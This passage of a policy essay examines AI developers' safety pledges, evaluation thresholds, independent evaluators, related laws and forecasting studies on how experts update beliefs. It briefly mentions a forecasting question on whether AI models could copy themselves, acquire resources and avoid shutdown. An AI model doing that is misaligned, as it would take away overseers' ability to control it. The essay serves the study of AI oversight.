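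A notice period is the best protection against a company amending its pledge when the pledge becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If weakening the policy had required 12 months' notice, the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 would still have applied in November, when the company announced that it had met its AI research threshold. The company could still make its rules stricter immediately, but a badly written rule that needed loosening would also last another year.

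Finally, the company could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the pledge. This makes the pledge a harder commitment in Bryan and colleagues' sense, but a rich company may treat the deposit as a fee for breaking it. If a delay would cost $2 billion in sales, losing a $500 million deposit won't prevent a breach unless the company also expects serious damage to its reputation.

### A model pledge

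A pledge that combined these options might read:

> We will use each new model only for safety work until an outside evaluator has tested it on 40 secret tasks with its safety filters off. If the upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate is 50% or higher, the restriction will continue until the evaluator confirms that our safeguards work. The evaluator decides whether the model has reached this level, and may publish its findings without our permission. We may dispute a result only for a fault listed in the annex, and the restriction will continue while the evaluator investigates. If we decide to weaken this pledge, we will announce the change 12 months in advance and will not apply it to models already in training. If the evaluator finds a breach, we will forfeit $500 million held by an independent trustee.

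The numbers are only examples. The annex would be the escape clause and might list faults such as broken test software or tasks that had leaked into the model's training data.

Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for a company to train a model for the test but stops outsiders from judging whether the tasks are sensible. The evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks beforehand, which would reveal nothing about them but would show later that nobody had swapped them. It could release the tasks after retiring them.

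Few companies would sign this today. A company that found the whole pledge too demanding could still adopt the notice period or give the evaluator the right to publish, neither of which requires it to stop anything.

### Eighteen tasks out of forty

Suppose a pledge applies if a model can complete at least half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 18 out of 40, or 45%. The 40 tasks are only a sample of the dangerous things someone might ask the model to do, so its true success rate could be higher or lower. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 30% to 60%.

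The company can release the model if the pledge uses the point estimate, because 45% is below the 50% threshold, but must hold it back if the pledge uses the upper end of the interval, which is 60%. A pledge worded only as "can complete half of the tasks" lets the company choose between these rules after seeing the result.

With 40 tasks, the pledge applies at 20 or more successes under the point-estimate rule and at 14 or more under the upper-bound rule. The table shows how often it would apply to models of different ability under each rule.

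| Model's true success rate | Point-estimate rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Under 1% | 30% |
| 40% | 13% | 79% |
| 55% | 79% | Over 99% |

Under the point-estimate rule, the company would miss a model with a true rate of 55% about one time in five, and would release this dangerous model without the extra safeguards. The upper-bound rule would almost never miss that model, but it would also restrict a model with a true rate of 40% about four times in five. The company and its customers would then lose months of use of a model that was below the threshold.

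The choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a safe one. For someone who had no opinion beforehand about the model's ability, a score of 18 out of 40 leaves about a 26.6% chance that the true success rate is at least 50%. Restricting the model is then better if missing a dangerous model would be more than about 2.8 times as bad as restricting a safe one (0.734 / 0.266 ≈ 2.8). The upper-bound rule seems right for tasks that could contribute to mass deaths, where missing a dangerous model is surely far worse than that, but it would be excessive for minor harms such as rude emails.

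The upper-bound rule also gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly. If a company ran 400 tasks and the model completed 180, the score would still be 45%, but the interval would narrow to about 40% to 50%, with its upper end just under the threshold. Under the point-estimate rule, a company that already has a score below the threshold gains nothing by running more tasks. These intervals assume that the tasks are independent. If many of them test the same skill, the evaluator may learn little more from 400 tasks than from 40.

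A real trial produced a similarly awkward result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading AI models. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it.

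So few people finished that the researchers also combined the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a pledge had applied only when AI at least doubled the likelihood of success, the point estimate would not have triggered it, but the upper bound would have.

### How a pledge can spoil the test

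Once a high score can delay a product, the company has a reason to want a low one. The easiest way to get a low score is to test the model badly, by giving it poor instructions, few attempts or no useful tools. Evaluators may do this without realising it, because they can stop looking for better methods once the score seems low enough.

Evaluation results depend on users' skill, even when nobody wants a low score. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and participants had trouble getting accurate answers for some tasks. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models.

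A pledge could therefore specify the minimum number of attempts, the tools and the hours of expert effort. It could also require that a second team be paid for each task they get the model to complete after the first team failed, and that the two teams' successes be combined into one score. If the first team gets the model to complete 12 of 40 tasks and the second adds three, the total of 15 triggers the upper-bound rule. A second team makes the evaluation more expensive and may achieve things that no realistic attacker could. The company and the evaluator should agree in advance how skilled an attacker the test is meant to represent.

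The company could also choose which result to emphasise. When Hong and colleagues counted all participants, AI did not significantly improve success at growing cells (69% with AI and 55% without, p = 0.059). Among people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the improvement was significant (80% and 63%, p = 0.025). The researchers had registered a different primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks, so neither result could replace it. The people who assessed the tasks also didn't know which group a participant was in. An AI developer could pledge to register a primary outcome and to use assessors who don't know participants' groups.

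A developer can also influence the result by choosing the evaluator. Anthropic excludes external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and says that reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. But it still chooses the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps appoint the board. It would be better if developers paid into a common fund and a third party assigned the evaluators. That wouldn't guarantee neutrality, because an organisation whose donors are worried about AI may have reasons to find danger. Occasionally having a second evaluator repeat the test would help to detect bias in either direction.

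If a company may release a model while it waits for a study of the model's risks, a slow study has the same effect as a pass. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Under the model pledge, the restriction applies until the evaluator reports, so the company has a strong reason to provide access quickly. The evaluator could then hold up a product indefinitely, so its contract would need a deadline, after which another evaluator could take over.

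A company could avoid the test by describing a new model as a minor update, so the pledge would need to define "new" by something measurable, such as the amount of additional training or an improvement on general ability tests.

### Laws and auditors

The law could provide some of the protection that a voluntary pledge lacks. Williams and Freund say that developers' frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

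SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes a company's own promises legally enforceable. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law does more to stop companies from secretly breaking their promises than from openly weakening them. The penalty is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a leading model, although a public finding that a company broke the law could do much more damage. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

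Laws like these may encourage companies to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to follow, and to separate their public ambitions from their legal duties. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its statutory obligations. Anyone checking which of Anthropic's promises a court might enforce would have to start with that document rather than the better-known policy.

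The EU's code of practice comes closer to an acceptance pledge. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, they commit to define in advance the level of risk they would accept, and to proceed only if a model meets that standard. The companies write the criteria themselves, but a regulator can question what they write.

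An executive order in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge US states' AI regulations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer therefore can't be sure how long the duties those regulations impose will last.

The federal government has begun to act as a judge itself, but largely in secret. Defense One (2026) reported that a June order called for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish the evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, especially those involving weapons. But if the trigger is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a company has met it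 or whether the government has applied it consistently.

Outside auditors may soon provide another check. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire them by 31 December under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what standards will apply.

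What the auditors can do will depend on their instructions. An auditor who checks only whether staff followed the company's procedures could approve a model that completed 18 of 40 dangerous tasks if those procedures used the point estimate. To enforce an acceptance pledge, the auditor would need to see the raw results, decide whether the trigger had been met, and be free to publish that decision.

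### Pledges by people who disagree about AI risk

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could make such pledges too, not just companies. They could say which findings would change their minds, and by how much.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to do this in April and May 2023. The concerned group were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

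The two groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate fell to 20% and the sceptics' rose to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

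The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Chance of this finding by 2030 | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
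|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

Participants gave the first two figures directly, and the researchers calculated the third. The sceptics were in effect pledging to multiply their estimate by ten, which would still leave them far below the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to this question to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

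A small expected change doesn't mean that the sceptics were stubborn. If someone thinks the risk is 0.1%, they can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because their future estimates have to average out to the present one. The same rule can be used to check any pledge about beliefs. In one of the report's examples, Alice thinks that the risk is 20% and that there is a 35% chance of a worrying finding, which would raise her estimate to 28%. The absence of that finding should then lower her estimate to 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20. Her pledge should therefore cover both results.

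The choice of judge mattered to these participants. Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics said they would move to 1% if superforecasters became much more worried, but would not move at all if leading safety researchers became much less worried. One participant objected that the answers to another question were "so extremely sensitive to what counts/who's judging" that the forecast was almost meaningless.

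Opponents who want to make pledges should therefore agree on a panel that includes members each side trusts. They may also need better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) test one way to find them. Experts draw up simplified networks of questions to show how the answer to one would affect the others.

### Did anyone move as promised?

Nobody seems to have published a check on whether these 22 people changed their minds as they said they would, and the question about METR remains open until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has followed up an earlier tournament, in which 38 of 172 questions now have answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines how accurate the forecasts were, not how well forecasters updated once they knew the answers, and a forecaster can do either well without the other.

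Two surveys about biological risk come closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and a partner then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

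The institute doesn't report asking the same experts again. But it later asked a different panel of 77 experts and superforecasters about the risk of a similar outbreak, and their median estimate was also 0.3%. If people had updated as the first panel said they would, the figure should have been closer to 1.5%. This is only weak evidence, because the panels differed and some forecasters may have thought that new safeguards offset the danger. In the first survey, experts who imagined a related increase in AI's abilities said that strong safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

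The second panel forecast the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The forecasters had also been asked how different results would change their estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

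Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of them had overestimated how much AI would help, so it is a little surprising that more than half did not lower their estimate of the risk. But some may never have thought the trial was very relevant. Parry and colleagues do not compare each person's change with what that person had said beforehand, which would show whether people kept their word. They have collected the answers needed for at least a rough comparison.

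### How many companies would a proper test need?

The ideal test of pledges would assign AI developers at random to make one or not, and then see which of them acted on unwelcome results. Suppose 40% would act without a pledge and 60% with one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

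Rounding up gives 95 developers per group, or 190 in total. All 190 would need to receive an adverse result, since welcome results don't test a pledge. If only three in ten received one, the study would have to start with more than 600 developers.

Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks. If six made a pledge and six did not, the difference would be statistically significant only if at least five more companies acted in one group than in the other. The test could therefore detect only a very large effect. The companies also watch and copy each other, so a pledge by one could affect the rest.

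Researchers could instead study the people who interpret evaluations. They could give 190 professional evaluators the same records of a model completing 18 of 40 dangerous tasks, along with a threshold that requires some judgment to apply. Half would be told that the company must publish a risk report for any model over the threshold, and half that it must stop using the model for six months. If fewer people in the second group judged the model to be over the threshold, the result would support Anthropic's claim that costly consequences discourage companies from declaring that a threshold has been crossed. Another version could vary whether evaluators commit to an interpretation before seeing the results. The study would probably underestimate the effect of the consequences, because participants would have no jobs or shares at stake.

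A second study could test whether making a pledge public affects whether people keep it. Before the next large trial of AI and laboratory skills, every forecaster on a panel would state privately what they would believe after each possible result. The researchers would then publish a random half of these statements with the forecasters' names. Everyone would have agreed beforehand that their statement might be published, so the two groups should be equally willing to commit in public. After the trial, the researchers would count how many people in each group had changed their beliefs by at least half as much as they had said they would.

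Panels large enough for two groups of 95, with some allowance for dropouts, already exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's impact twice, nine months apart. Adding a third group that made no advance statement would show whether the statement itself had an effect, but would require 285 people in total. The study would need to cover several trials, because with only one, the researchers might learn only how people react to that particular result.

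Neither of these studies requires anyone to give up money. To test pledges that put money at stake, researchers could work with large buyers of AI systems, such as hospitals and government departments, which between them deal with hundreds of suppliers. The buyers could require a randomly chosen half of their suppliers to state, before an independent test, the score at which they would withdraw the product. The researchers would then compare how the two groups responded to poor scores. A company that sells appointment software has less to lose than a frontier developer, but it still has sales to protect, and there are enough such companies to fill both groups.

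For the frontier developers themselves, the best option is probably a public register of all their pledges, kept by someone outside the industry. It would record each pledge's exact wording before the evaluation, any later amendments, the result, and what the company did within a fixed period. There are too few companies for the register to provide a reliable estimate of how much pledges help, but it would include pledges that companies kept without attracting attention and those they withdrew before a result could test them.
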